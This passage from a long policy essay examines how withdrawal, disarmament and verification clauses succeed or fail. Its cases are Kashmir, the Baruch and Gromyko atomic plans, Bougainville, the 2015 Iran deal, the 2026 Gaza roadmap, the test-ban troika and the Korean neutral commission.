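India and Pakistan also disagreed about the militia. Nehru had claimed that it was a police force, which would have kept it out of any troop reduction. Pakistan replied that the militia had fought in 1948, had officers on loan from the Indian Army and had grown to more than 7,000 men. Dixon had already sided with Pakistan. He thought that a show of force by the militia was inconsistent with a fair plebiscite, especially as the State government had such an interest in the result.

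In July 1952 Graham dropped the formula and suggested ranges instead. The Security Council endorsed them in December and urged the parties to pick specific numbers within them. The parties did not, and after a last round of talks in Geneva in February 1953 Graham concluded that he could do no more. At the UN Security Council's *768th Meeting* (1957), the British delegate, Sir Pierson Dixon, described the remaining obstacle as Pakistan's fear of facing 21,000 Indian and State troops with only 6,000 Azad troops.

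| Position | India's side of the line | Pakistan's side of the line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, March 1952 | 21,000 regulars and 6,000 militia | 4,000 in a civil armed force | 6.75 to 1 |
| Pakistan, February 1952 | No total given | No total given | 1.25 to 1 |
| Graham, July 1952 | 12,000 to 18,000 | 3,000 to 6,000 | Between 2 and 6 to 1 |
| The gap as Britain described it, 1957 | 21,000, including State forces | 6,000 Azad troops | 3.5 to 1 |

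The gap was much wider in the ratios than in absolute numbers. The 21,000 was only 3,000 above the top of Graham's range, and 6,000 was within his range for the other side. But if India had kept 21,000 men, Pakistan's formula would have allowed almost 17,000 on the other side.

Both sides withdrew many troops without an agreement. By April 1952, Graham estimated, each had cut its forces in the state by more than half since the ceasefire. India was also removing a division of about 18,000 men unconditionally. Each government could apparently spare many soldiers, but the two could not agree on the last ones, which mattered most for defence and for influence over voters.

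### The two governments' reasons

India held that the accession had made Kashmir legally Indian, that Pakistan had invaded it, and that the UN was asking the victim to make concessions. It had wanted the UN to declare Pakistan the aggressor, but accepted resolutions that did not do so. It could still point out that they required Pakistan to withdraw all its troops and India only the bulk of its own. Equal reductions, joint administration or a fixed ratio would have removed that difference and implied that Pakistan had gained a claim to Kashmir by sending in its army.

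India also had a practical worry that the tribesmen, who had come through Pakistan once, could come again after most of the Indian Army had left. To address this, McNaughton asked Pakistan for an unconditional guarantee against new raids.

Pakistan had given up its demand for equal status in the resolutions, but it did not agree to withdraw completely while India's part remained undefined. The commission had assured Pakistan that, once it began to withdraw, its further withdrawals would be related to India's. If Pakistan removed its last regulars first, it would lose its means of protecting the Azad area and its main way of pressing India to reduce its forces. India could then offer a small reduction and call it the bulk, and Pakistan could do little more than complain to the Security Council. This is the commitment problem again, although Pakistan's army would only have been across the border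 and might have returned if Pakistan was willing to fight a new war.

Pakistan's foreign minister also argued that neither army should be able to intimidate the voters, and that India's security needs could not justify a force large enough to do so.

Graham describes how the two sides' refusals reinforced each other. India and the UN could not agree on how many Indian troops would withdraw or in what stages, so Pakistan kept its remaining troops in Kashmir. India then cited those troops as a reason to reject proposals that would lead to a plebiscite. Sir Pierson Dixon thought both sides were acting out of fear. In 1957 Pakistan proposed a temporary UN force to break the deadlock, and Britain wanted to explore the idea, but India had long opposed any international force in Kashmir.

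### Did they want the vote?

All this assumes that both governments wanted a plebiscite and could not find a safe way to hold one. One or both may have preferred not to hold it, in which case better drafting would have achieved little.

There is some evidence of this on India's side. In December 1948, just before accepting the plebiscite, Nehru stressed how hard it would be to hold and asked the commission to consider other ways of finding out what people wanted. Owen Dixon concluded that India was unwilling to accept the conditions needed for a free vote. Meanwhile, the ruling party in Indian-held Kashmir was planning an elected assembly to determine the state's future. The Security Council declared in 1951 and 1957 that no decision by this assembly could replace a plebiscite. India also turned down arbitration, a neutral administration and neutral troops, each of which might have made a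 vote safer.

On the other hand, India repeatedly promised a plebiscite in public, accepted most of Graham's proposals and withdrew a division without getting anything in return. Public promises are weak evidence, but withdrawing the division was a real concession. India could also have wanted to keep foreign soldiers and officials out for reasons unrelated to the vote, such as protecting its newly won sovereignty.

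Pakistan accepted more of the mediators' plans than India did, which makes it look keener. But those plans improved its position compared with the resolutions, and it may have expected India to reject them, so it had little to lose by accepting. It also kept part of its army in Kashmir after promising to withdraw it, and it was willing to discuss partition with a vote in only one region.

The mediators could see what each government refused, but not what it would have done if its demands had been met. Cabinet papers from New Delhi and Karachi would be better evidence. The UN record seems to offer stronger evidence of reluctance by India than by Pakistan, but it is not conclusive for either.

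The vague wording mattered even if India was reluctant to hold a plebiscite. A government that doesn't want a vote can reject each proposal as inconsistent with a vague text and still claim to support a plebiscite. If the resolutions had limited India to, say, 18,000 soldiers after a certain date, it could still have refused to comply, but other governments could have seen the refusal more easily.

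### A checklist for a withdrawal clause

The Kashmir dispute suggests six things that a withdrawal clause should settle before anyone moves:

- **Assets.** The clause names every category that counts, including militias, local recruits and anything a party might later call police. A limit on AI chips would need the same kind of list.
- **Numbers.** It gives figures, or a formula whose inputs both sides have already accepted.
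- **Residual forces.** It states how many may stay, of what kind, under whose command and for what purpose.
- **Places and dates.** It fixes where forces leave from, where they go, and when each stage starts and ends.
- **Observer.** Both sides accept the same person or body to confirm each stage.
- **Disputed categories.** It names someone who can decide whether a doubtful case counts, and makes that decision binding.

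The resolutions of 1948 and 1949 meet one of these conditions fully, and Graham's talks made progress on several others.

| Condition | Resolutions of 1948 and 1949 | After Graham's talks |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Partly: Pakistani regulars and tribesmen named, Azad forces and militia not | Azad forces named, militia disputed |
| Numbers | All of Pakistan's troops, but only the "bulk" of India's | Ranges suggested, no figures agreed |
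| Residual forces | A "minimum" for law and order, which India could read as including defence | Size and type disputed |
| Places and dates | Stages left for later talks | Deadline of 15 July 1952 proposed, but India wanted the numbers first |
| Observer | Yes: the commission | Yes: the UN representative |
| Disputed categories | No rule | Final decision by the UN representative, but only on the detailed programme |

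The checklist comes from Kashmir, so the Kashmir texts do badly on it, as expected. The ceasefire in the same August resolution is a somewhat fairer test. The commission defined each side's forces to include everyone fighting, "organised and unorganised". The parties fixed a time, agreed on a line and accepted UN military observers. The ceasefire held with minor violations for about sixteen years, until the war of 1965. So the same two governments, with the same mistrust, could keep an agreement that met most of the conditions. However, a ceasefire is easier to keep than a withdrawal, because neither army has to give up anything it holds.

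The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so the negotiators did not have to agree on how many each side could keep. The clause on Pakistan's regular army likewise required all soldiers to leave, and nobody argued about what "all" meant. When a party must keep something, as India insisted on doing, the drafters have to spend most of their effort on what it keeps.

The rule for settling disputes needs particular care. India had refused outside arbitration, yet both governments accepted Graham's twelfth proposal, which sent disagreements first to his military adviser and then to Graham for a final decision. The proposal covered only disagreements over the detailed programme, which representatives of both governments, assisted by their military advisers, would draw up once the governments had settled the main terms. The governments never settled those terms, so Graham never used the procedure.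 A rule that applied from the day of signature could have let him decide whether the militia counted as troops, though India might not have accepted such a rule.

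## Settling the order of steps in advance

Two governments can agree on what each will give up and still fail to reach a deal because neither will go first. In June 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed eliminating atomic bombs, but they put the steps in opposite orders. After nearly two years and more than 200 meetings, they had not agreed on an order.

### The Baruch and Gromyko plans

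In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, asked the commission to create an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, and license and inspect the rest. His speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), puts disarmament after control. Once the authority was working and penalties for violations were in place, the production of bombs would stop, the United States would dispose of the bombs it had, and the authority would receive full information on how to produce atomic energy.

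Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention banning atomic weapons. States would destroy their stocks within three months of ratification and pass laws against violations within six. Each government would police itself. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's official history, *Negotiating International Control*, Gromyko wanted states to consider enforcement measures only after the ban took effect.

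Baruch's order of steps would have left the Soviet Union vulnerable. The authority's first task would have been a survey of the world's uranium. Bertrand Goldschmidt, then scientific adviser to the French delegation, recalls in *A forerunner of the NPT* that this meant admitting foreign staff to the Soviet Union long before the United States had to surrender a bomb. The Soviet government relied on keeping the locations of its factories and bases secret to protect them from an American atomic attack. Once inspectors had found them, it could not have made those locations secret again. It would also have handed its uranium to the authority, so if the United States had stopped halfway, the Soviet Union would have lost its secrecy and had no bomb programme of its own.

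Gromyko's order of steps would have exposed the United States, which was demobilising its army and counted on the bomb to offset Soviet divisions in Europe. The United States would have destroyed its atomic weapons with no inspectors in place to check whether anyone else was building them. It would have kept its scientists and factories, so it could probably have rebuilt faster than anyone else could start, but it would have had no reliable warning that it needed to.

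Baruch accepted that control would have to come in stages and said the authority's charter should fix them, but he did not list them in his speech. Under the American report behind his plan, the United States would hand over first its know-how, then its plants, its nuclear material, and finally its finished weapons. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* instead describes cuts in the American stockpile after each stage of control, which would have shared the risk more evenly.

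Who would decide that a stage was complete also mattered. In *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, Gromyko (1946) sent Moscow a text that Baruch had put forward on 5 December. The text gave this decision to the commission, where the Soviet Union could count only on Poland. The other members could have kept finding Soviet control incomplete while the United States retained its bombs.

### How much the veto mattered

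Baruch also wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over punishment for atomic violations. He thought a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. But the Soviet Union had made the veto a major condition of joining the UN. The report behind Baruch's plan had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union, and he added the clause himself.

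The order of steps was probably a harder problem than the veto, though the veto dispute was also serious. American officials disagreed about the veto, so they might have given way on it. According to the Department of Energy, they never considered concessions on the authority or the staged plan.

The dispute over the order also continued after a large Soviet concession. In June 1947 Gromyko proposed an international commission with its own inspectors, who would visit mines and plants periodically and investigate suspected violations. He still insisted that the ban take effect before states created the inspectorate. The Western majority rejected the proposal in April 1948 by nine votes to two, saying it was completely unrealistic to expect a state to renounce atomic weapons without assurance that others could not make them. The majority also objected that the plan had no means of prompt enforcement,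 so the question of the veto also remained unresolved.

A third explanation is that neither government would have given up the bomb in any order. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build one. The first Soviet reactor started up only days before the commission voted ten to none for Baruch's plan at the end of December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In October a Soviet diplomat had privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside control. Documents from Stalin's files, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that he approved an offer of international inspection that November. But the Wilson Center warns that this does not mean he wanted an agreement, and Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb.

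Goldschmidt, who helped draft the 1948 rejection, later wondered whether it had wasted a unique chance. He thought the Soviet inspection offer might have led to a treaty that limited the world to two nuclear powers with small stocks, though he did not think either side would have renounced the bomb by then. The timetable for dismantling American bombs, he thought, could have come later. In 1947 he had put the chances of a general agreement at perhaps one in fifty, up from one in ten thousand. A better order of steps would probably not have saved Baruch's plan, but it might have made a more limited agreement possible.

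### Ten rounds of disarmament

Breaking disarmament into small steps limits how much each side risks at a time, but this remedy may not be enough. An example with invented figures shows why.

Two sides, A and B, disarm in ten rounds. In each round A takes a step, an inspector confirms it, and B follows. Each step leaves the side that takes it 10 worse off and the other side 13 better off. Each side therefore gains 3 from a completed round and 30 from all ten.

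In round ten, once A has taken its step, B has nothing more to receive and would lose 10 by taking its own step, so it stops. A can foresee this and will not take its tenth step, because it would lose 10 and get nothing in return. Round nine is now the last round that could happen, and B has the same reason to stop there. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the two sides never start.

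Suppose B first leaves a deposit with a neutral body. The neutral returns it after an inspector has verified B's tenth step, and B loses it by stopping earlier. If B stops in round *k*, it saves the cost of the steps it still owes but loses the value of the steps that A would still have taken. Before counting the deposit, its gain from stopping is

10(11 − *k*) − 13(10 − *k*) = 3*k* − 20

This is negative in the early rounds and reaches its highest value, 10, in round ten, so a deposit above 10 is enough for every round. A doesn't need to leave a deposit, because it always moves first and would only lose 3 a round by stopping.

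Small steps also make the deposit affordable. If the two sides exchanged everything in a single round, B could save 100 by stopping, so its deposit would have to exceed 100.

The example assumes that both sides know there are exactly ten rounds, care only about these payoffs, and expect each other to reason in the same way. In laboratory games like this, people usually cooperate for a while before somebody stops, so complete unravelling is an extreme case. The example also assumes that the inspector never misses a failure. If B expected the inspector to miss one failure in five, the deposit would have to exceed 12.5. B will also hand over the deposit only if it trusts the neutral to return it.

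The least realistic assumption is that a party loses the same amount at every step. The last few weapons are usually worth far more to their owner than the first few. If B lost 40 by taking its final step, the deposit would have to exceed 40. If that step left B unable to defend itself, perhaps no deposit would be large enough.

No deposit is needed if the relationship has no known end and is likely enough to continue. Suppose that after each round there is some probability *p* of another, and that A stops for good if B does. B then saves 10 by stopping but loses an expected 3*p*/(1 − *p*) in later rounds, so it does better to continue if *p* is above 10/13, or about 77 percent. Disarmament has to end, since a side eventually runs out of weapons to destroy, but the two sides may still trade or have other agreements that a breach would put at risk. The threat of retaliation helps only if the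 injured side survives to carry it out, which Fearon's gunslinger could not do.

### Bougainville

Separatists in Bougainville, an island region of Papua New Guinea, fought the government from 1988 until a truce in 1997. The peace agreement, signed on 30 August 2001, tied weapons disposal to changes in the law. It promised the region autonomy and a later referendum on independence in return for disarmament.

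Weapons disposal had three stages. Fighters first handed their weapons to their commanders. The commanders then put them in containers with two locks, and UN observers held one of the keys. The parties did not have to decide what would finally happen to the weapons until after that.

Papua New Guinea's parliament passed the constitutional amendments on Bougainville's autonomy and referendum in March 2002, but they could not take effect until the UN observers had verified the second stage of weapons disposal. The observers did so in July 2003, and the amendments took effect the next month. In December the parties agreed to destroy the weapons. By mid-2005 the UN had overseen the destruction of roughly 2,000, and Bougainville had elected its first autonomous government.

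This order left neither side badly exposed. The fighters could read the amendments before they locked their guns in the containers, and they still held one key when the amendments took effect. The government did not have to grant autonomy until it knew the guns were locked up. But the UN could count only the weapons of groups that took part, and one faction, which controlled the area around the Panguna copper mine, stayed out and kept its arms.

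The agreement also required the referendum to take place between ten and fifteen years after the first autonomous government was elected. Voting began on 23 November 2019, some months before that period ended, and about 98 percent of valid votes were for independence.

The Bougainville Peace Agreement required the governments of Papua New Guinea and Bougainville to consult each other about the result of the independence referendum, and it left the final decision to Papua New Guinea's parliament. It did not specify any further steps or set a deadline. Parliament had still not decided by 2025, when Bougainville's leaders named 1 September 2027 as the day they intended to become independent.

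### The Iran deal of 2015

The nuclear deal that Iran made with six powers and the European Union on 14 July 2015 also used an outside body's report as a trigger. On 18 October 2015, called Adoption Day, the United States and the European Union issued the legal orders for lifting sanctions, but the orders would take effect only when the IAEA reported that Iran had carried out a list of nuclear steps.

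Iran then cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104. It shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed the work, and the sanctions were lifted the same day. Iran did the physical work first, but the other side had already signed the agreement to lift sanctions, and no government had to vote again to put it into effect.

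The deal also included a rule known as snapback. Any state in the deal could complain to the Security Council that another was seriously failing to perform. UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Baruch had wanted to stop a state from using its veto to protect a violator, and under snapback the veto helped the accuser instead.

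The sequence ran as planned until 8 May 2018, when Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year and then exceeded them in stages. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, against a limit of 3.67 percent. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, and the UN sanctions returned a month later, though Iran, Russia and China disputed this. By then Iran had restricted the IAEA's access, after Israeli and American air strikes in June.

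The IAEA could certify what Iran had done, but no outside body certified whether the other side was keeping its promises. The United States had also made no deposit that it would forfeit by leaving. An earlier interim deal came closer to using a deposit, because from January 2014 the other powers released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen oil money in instalments as Iran carried out its steps. But this put pressure only on Iran, and no neutral body held the money.

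### Gaza under Resolution 2803

In Gaza, three steps depend on one another: the Israeli army's withdrawal, the disarmament of Hamas, and the arrival of an interim administration to replace Hamas's government. On 17 November 2025, a month after a ceasefire signed at Sharm el-Sheikh, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2803, which endorsed an American peace plan, put a US-led Board of Peace in charge of it, and authorised an International Stabilization Force. The board and the force may operate until 31 December 2027, according to the United Nations.

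Under the text published by the United Nations, the Israeli army withdraws according to milestones and timeframes "linked to demilitarization". The army, the stabilisation force, the guarantor states and the United States are to agree on these, but Hamas is not included. Israel may also keep troops in a security perimeter until Gaza is "properly secure". These phrases are about as vague as "the bulk" of India's forces was in Kashmir.

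The Board of Peace tried to set the order of steps with a 15-point roadmap, which Hamas accepted on 30 July 2026. Axios' *Trump touts "historic" agreement to disarm Hamas, rebuild Gaza* (2026) reported that the roadmap provides for reciprocal, verified steps over seven to eight months. The text, which The Jerusalem Post published in full, allows each phase to start only when a verification committee has certified the previous one. The committee's members come from the guarantor states, the Board and the stabilisation force.

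| Step | What the roadmap requires first | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Israel meets its remaining ceasefire commitments, including an end to military operations | Nothing | Partly done, with strikes continuing |
| The parties settle a timetable | Approval of the roadmap by all parties, then 14 days | Hamas has accepted the roadmap, Israel has rejected it |
| A committee of Palestinian technocrats enters Gaza | A finished timetable | Waiting for Israel's permission |
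| The stabilisation force deploys | No condition stated | Approved by Israel on 29 November |
| Hamas and other factions give up heavy weapons and tunnels | Israel's ceasefire commitments, the committee's entry and the force's deployment | Not begun |
| Israel withdraws in phases | An agreed timetable, linked to the handover of weapons | Not begun |

The 14 days start only when all parties have approved the roadmap, so Israel's rejection has kept them from starting. The word "linked" also leaves unclear whether a withdrawal comes before, after or alongside the handover of weapons. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *In Trump Gaza deal, Hamas disarms, Israel withdraws* (2026) noted within days that neither side wanted to go first.

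The two sides soon interpreted the text in opposite ways. A Hamas negotiator said the group would take no step towards disarming until Israel pulled back to the ceasefire line. That would have reduced the area Israel held from about 64 percent of Gaza to 53 percent, according to The American Conservative's *The Board of Peace’s New Gaza Deal Faces Major Hurdles*. Later in August the Board took Israel's side. It said Hamas had promised the mediators that withdrawal beyond that line would begin only after Hamas had given up its light weapons, heavy weapons and tunnels, as The Media Line's *Board of Peace Backs Hamas Disarmament-First Gaza Framework* reports. The Board's position is hard to reconcile with the roadmap, which links disarmament to a withdrawal "in phases".

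On 29 November 2026 Israel's security cabinet agreed to let the stabilisation force in, but it did not approve the Palestinian committee or the new police. The Times of Israel's *Top Board of Peace envoy* (2026) points out that the Board cannot carry out its disarmament plan without them. Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's director-general, said on 4 December that he expected the force within 30 to 60 days, according to Associated Press' *International force could enter Gaza in a month*. Its commander spoke of some 500 troops. The Hamas-run police would hand over their weapons first, followed by the armed factions. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, still maintained that Hamas had to disarm completely before any other step could be taken.

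The steps therefore depend on each other in a circle. Hamas does not have to start disarming until the committee is in Gaza, the committee needs Israel's permission to enter, and Israel wants Hamas disarmed first. Each side can use the other's delay to excuse its own. Mladenov told the Security Council that neither could treat this as "license for its own inaction", according to Arab News' *Collapse of Gaza ceasefire would leave no peace plan to return to*, but the roadmap has no penalty for doing so.

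Israel could probably break the deadlock with the least sacrifice by admitting the committee, since it would not have to move any soldiers and could withdraw its permission later. The American ambassador to the UN asked for this on 30 November. He also called it unacceptable that Hamas was still armed four months after agreeing to disarm, as JNS's *Board of Peace rep praises latest Gaza developments* reports.

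Hamas might still refuse to disarm once the committee arrived. The Times of Israel's *Board of Peace hails Gaza ‘turning point’* argues that Hamas has little reason to give up its weapons, since it aims to survive and fight again later, and the stabilisation force will not disarm it by force. The day after Israel's cabinet decision, a Hamas leader said the group remained committed to jihad. Israel, with the Board's support, is holding back reconstruction until Hamas disarms. This resembles the deposit in the ten-round example, but civilians in tents suffer most from the delay, and Hamas's leaders may value their weapons more than new housing. Israel's intentions are uncertain too. A Board adviser told The Jerusalem Post that Israelis who wondered why demilitarisation had not begun should ask their own government.

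### Choosing an order

If both sides act simultaneously, neither has to go first, but few steps can happen at the same moment. Governments can lift sanctions in an afternoon, whereas Iran needed three months to remove some 13,000 centrifuges and do the rest of its work. In both the Iran deal and the Bougainville agreement, one side did slow physical work after the other had put its concession in a signed legal text, which took effect once an outside body confirmed the work. This suits a trade of weapons for laws or money better than a trade of weapons for weapons, where both sides have slow work to do. In the ten-round example, simultaneous moves would also tempt both sides to hold back, so both would have to leave a deposit.

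Small alternating steps limit what either side can lose at once, but some concessions are hard to divide. The United States had only about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946, so it could not have given up one bomb for each of a long series of Soviet steps. More steps also mean more findings that both sides have to accept, and a party that wants to delay can dispute any of them.

Negotiators also have to choose whether each step depends on a condition or happens on a fixed date. A condition protects a side from giving something up before it gets what it was promised, but it also lets the other side, or whoever judges the condition, stop the process. A fixed date prevents endless delay, but it may arrive when one side has done nothing. The Bougainville agreement combined the two by making early steps wait for UN verification while setting an outer limit for the referendum. Similarly, at a later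 stage of the Iran deal, further sanctions were to end eight years after Adoption Day, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Under both agreements, delay alone could not postpone the next step forever. By contrast, one party can keep the Gaza roadmap's 14-day limit from starting, and the verification committee can extend it.

A deadline works best for a step that leaves both sides able to defend themselves, such as a vote, a review or the publication of a declaration. A government is unlikely to promise to scrap its last missiles by a set date, whatever its rival has done.

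Starting with reversible steps makes it less dangerous to trust the other side. Commanders in Bougainville locked up their weapons before anyone destroyed them, and Iran put many of its centrifuges into storage under IAEA monitoring. Owners of AI chips could likewise power them down before having to destroy any. But reversible steps are also easier to abandon. The United States had mostly waived its sanctions on Iran without repealing them. This helped Barack Obama's administration make the nuclear deal without Congress voting to change the law, but it also let Donald Trump restore the sanctions on his own authority. Iran could then take its centrifuges out of storage, though it could not easily recover the core of its Arak reactor.

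Opening a secret site to inspectors cannot be fully reversed, because they will still know what they saw even if the host expels them the next day. The Baruch Plan required this kind of step from the Soviet Union near the beginning and left dismantling the American bombs until near the end. Starting with sites both sides already knew about, and opening the secret ones only as the bombs were dismantled, would have exposed the Soviet Union less. It would also have given the United States less assurance at the start, requiring it to accept some risk of a hidden Soviet programme while it still had bombs of its own.

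## Appointing an administrator and fixing its voting rule

When an outside body's finding triggers the next step, the body must be able to reach one. That depends on who sits on it, how they vote, and who can remove them or cut off their funding. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union bargained over all of these in the nuclear test ban talks of 1958 to 1962. A commission in Korea had already shown how badly an evenly divided body could work.

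### The test ban Administrator

The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. The three governments were planning an organisation to detect secret nuclear tests, with a worldwide network of control posts, air-sampling flights, and visits to sites where instruments had recorded a suspicious tremor. Under the Western plan, the land posts would have needed roughly 10,000 people, more than twice the staff of the UN Secretariat.

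According to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), the West wanted a single Administrator to run this organisation under a commission of member states. He would send out inspectors whenever the evidence met criteria fixed in advance. The first Soviet plan had no chief executive. Soviet citizens would staff the posts in the Soviet Union while one or two foreign controllers watched, and each of the three powers could veto any major decision. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, said that under his plan each side would "control" the other, by which he meant little more than gathering information.

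By March 1959 the Soviet Union had accepted an Administrator, provided that all three powers approved his appointment and that he answered to the commission. The two sides later agreed that he should not represent either of them, which probably meant choosing someone from an uncommitted country. In July 1960 they settled on five deputies, two from each side and one from an uncommitted country. They still disagreed about who would appoint the deputies and how tightly the commission would direct the Administrator, but Jacobson and Stein doubt that the control organisation was by then the main obstacle to a treaty.

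When the talks resumed on 21 March 1961, John F. Kennedy's new administration had a list of concessions to offer. Before the Western delegates could speak, Tsarapkin withdrew Soviet support for a single Administrator. He proposed a council of three instead, with one member each for the Soviet Union and its allies, the Western powers and their allies, and the neutral states. The idea became known as the troika, after the Russian sledge drawn by three horses.

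Tsarapkin said the three would "act in agreement", but he never explained whether they would vote or whether a vote had to be unanimous. American officials assumed that unanimity was required. John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, wrote in a memorandum in the US Department of State's *Airgram From the Department of State* that the council could do nothing unless all three members agreed.

The Soviet reason was the UN operation in the Congo, where Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld had directed the troops the UN sent in 1960. The Soviet government thought he had used the operation against its interests. That September, Nikita Khrushchev demanded that three people replace the Secretary-General, and his diplomats then proposed the same idea in other negotiations. Tsarapkin told the test ban conference that his side was "never again going to be caught with a neutral", according to TIME.

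The Soviet Union also had an older grievance about extended terms. When the Security Council could not agree on a successor to the first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, the UN extended his term over strong Soviet opposition. In late 1959 the United States proposed that the test ban Administrator likewise stay in office until his successor was appointed, and the Soviet Union firmly rejected the idea. In 1960 it accepted staggered terms for the Administrator and his first deputy, so that if the powers could not agree on a new Administrator, a deputy they had all approved would still be in office.

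These precautions cover an administrator's appointment and the end of the term, but the Congo crisis had made Moscow worry about the years in between, when an administrator has to make decisions that nobody foresaw.

McCloy objected that the council would amount to "a nullification of the concept of an independent inspection or verification system". The Western plan required no vote on an inspection once the evidence met the criteria. If three heads had to agree, the Soviet member could block an inspection to which the treaty already entitled the other side. McCloy also feared that the Soviet Union would demand the same arrangement for general disarmament and at the UN.

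The United States eventually addressed the Soviet worry on 30 August 1961, when it offered to let any seven of the commission's eleven members dismiss the Administrator. The two sides had already agreed that the commission would have four members from each bloc and three uncommitted ones. The Soviet bloc could therefore have removed an Administrator without Western votes if it persuaded all three uncommitted members. Nobody discussed the offer, because Moscow announced that evening that it would resume nuclear testing.

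The timing suggests the troika may have been a pretext. Preparations for the Soviet tests must have been under way by March, and in June the Soviet Union implied it would drop the troika if the West merged the test ban into talks on general disarmament. Jacobson and Stein consider the motive unclear. They point out that Soviet anger about the Congo was real and that Soviet negotiators had distrusted a single executive from the start. In November 1961 the Soviet Union proposed relying on national technical means alone. The treaty the three powers signed in 1963 has no control organisation, but it doesn't cover underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from outside.

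### The Korean commission

The Korean War ended on 27 July 1953 with an armistice between the American-led United Nations Command and the North Korean and Chinese commanders. Neither side could bring in reinforcements. Each could replace a worn-out aircraft or gun with another of the same type and rotate up to 35,000 troops a month, but only through five named ports of entry on its side of the armistice line. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission would check the troops and equipment passing through these ports.

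The UN Command originally wanted the two sides to inspect each other without restriction. The northern side refused and suggested neutral inspectors at the ports instead, according to *Die Schweiz und die NNSC* (Zala, Steiner and Bär, 2023). The UN Command proposed Sweden, Switzerland and Norway, and the northern side proposed Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. The UN Command would not accept the Soviet Union as neutral, so in May 1952 the negotiators dropped both Norway and the Soviet Union.

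The armistice defined a neutral nation as one whose combat forces had not fought in Korea, so two Soviet allies qualified. The Swiss foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, saw the same problem with his own country's role and told his colleagues in August 1952 that Switzerland would be the neutral of one of the warring parties.

The commission had four members and nobody to break a tie. Selwyn Lloyd, a British minister, described the results in a written answer to Parliament in May 1954, recorded in Hansard. Between November 1953 and January 1954 the UN Command asked four times for an investigation into claims that the Communist armies were holding South Korean prisoners and forcing them to serve. The Polish and Czechoslovak members voted against all four requests, and because each vote was tied two to two, no team went.

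Even a team that did go might see little. In October 1953 the UN Command asked for an inspection of the airfield at Uiju, near the Chinese border, where it believed North Korea had brought in fighter aircraft in crates. The Polish and Czechoslovak members first refused, then delayed. When the inspectors got in, they found no crates, but according to Lloyd they saw many new combat aircraft. The Swiss member asked for the flight records, but the base commander refused to produce them. The records would have helped show whether the aircraft had arrived before or after the armistice.

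The commission then could not agree on what to report. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) describes how the Czechoslovak side wanted a joint report saying the aircraft had been there during the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not sign it, so there was no report. The northern side had earlier requested an inquiry into how its Red Cross delegation was treated at prison camps in the South, and that inquiry had ended the same way.

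Routine inspections in the North were hardly more useful. Teams had to give two hours' notice and could not examine original documents, and their findings always matched the North Korean declarations exactly. Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, inspected a railway station at Sinuiju with about thirty people, and they saw many boxes of apples.

Lloyd also compared what each side had reported by the end of February 1954:

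| | UN Command | Communist side |
|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft brought in | 2,434 | 0 |
| Combat aircraft removed | 2,838 | 0 |
| Weapons brought in | 8,189 | 1 |
| Weapons removed | 57,548 | 9 |

Britain had fought on the UN side, so Lloyd was not a neutral witness. His figures do not prove smuggling, and the two sides used different reporting procedures, according to a May 1954 letter summarised by Dodis (1954), a Swiss archive of diplomatic documents. Still, it is hard to believe that a large army replaced only one weapon in seven months.

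### Complaints against both sides

The southern side was also at fault. Grafström complained in November 1953 that the UN Command handled its reports on combat material carelessly. From April 1954 the South imposed restrictions like the North's, so inspectors there could no longer see original documents and had to apply before checking troop rotations. Both sides also sent soldiers wearing armbands into the demilitarised zone and called them police.

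South Korea's government had never regarded the commission as neutral. Around New Year 1955, its police chief encouraged the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave the country "peacefully", since he could not guarantee their safety. American officials accused the same two delegations of spying. They also believed the commission was restricting the wrong side, because the UN Command reported its equipment and kept old models while the North rearmed unseen.

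Sweden and Switzerland wanted to leave the mission or at least shrink it, but doing so at the request of the United States would have made them look like its agents. According to Zala and colleagues, the Swiss government felt unable to withdraw on its own initiative because the southern side wanted it to withdraw. Switzerland therefore stayed on a commission it thought was failing in order to preserve its neutrality.

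The UN Command ended the inspections itself. On 31 May 1956 it announced that it was suspending the armistice provisions on inspection in South Korea, and it told the teams at Inchon, Pusan and Kunsan to leave. The commission agreed to withdraw its teams from both halves of the country, and the last team reached the commission's headquarters at Panmunjom on 12 June. A year later the UN Command also suspended the ban on new weapons. Jonsson points out that the armistice allowed amendments only by agreement between the two commanders, so the UN Command, which had complained most about violations, openly broke the armistice.

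A tie-breaking vote would have helped. The armistice negotiators provided one in the separate commission they created for prisoners who refused to go home, which had the same four countries as members and India as chair. With an Indian vote, the supervisory commission could have sent more teams to the North and issued a majority report on Uiju, but it still could not have obtained the flight records or gained access to the rest of the border. Grafström thought effective control would need about a hundred inspection sites, rather than five on each side. The voting rule was one cause of the failure, but probably not the largest.

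### What happens when nobody agrees

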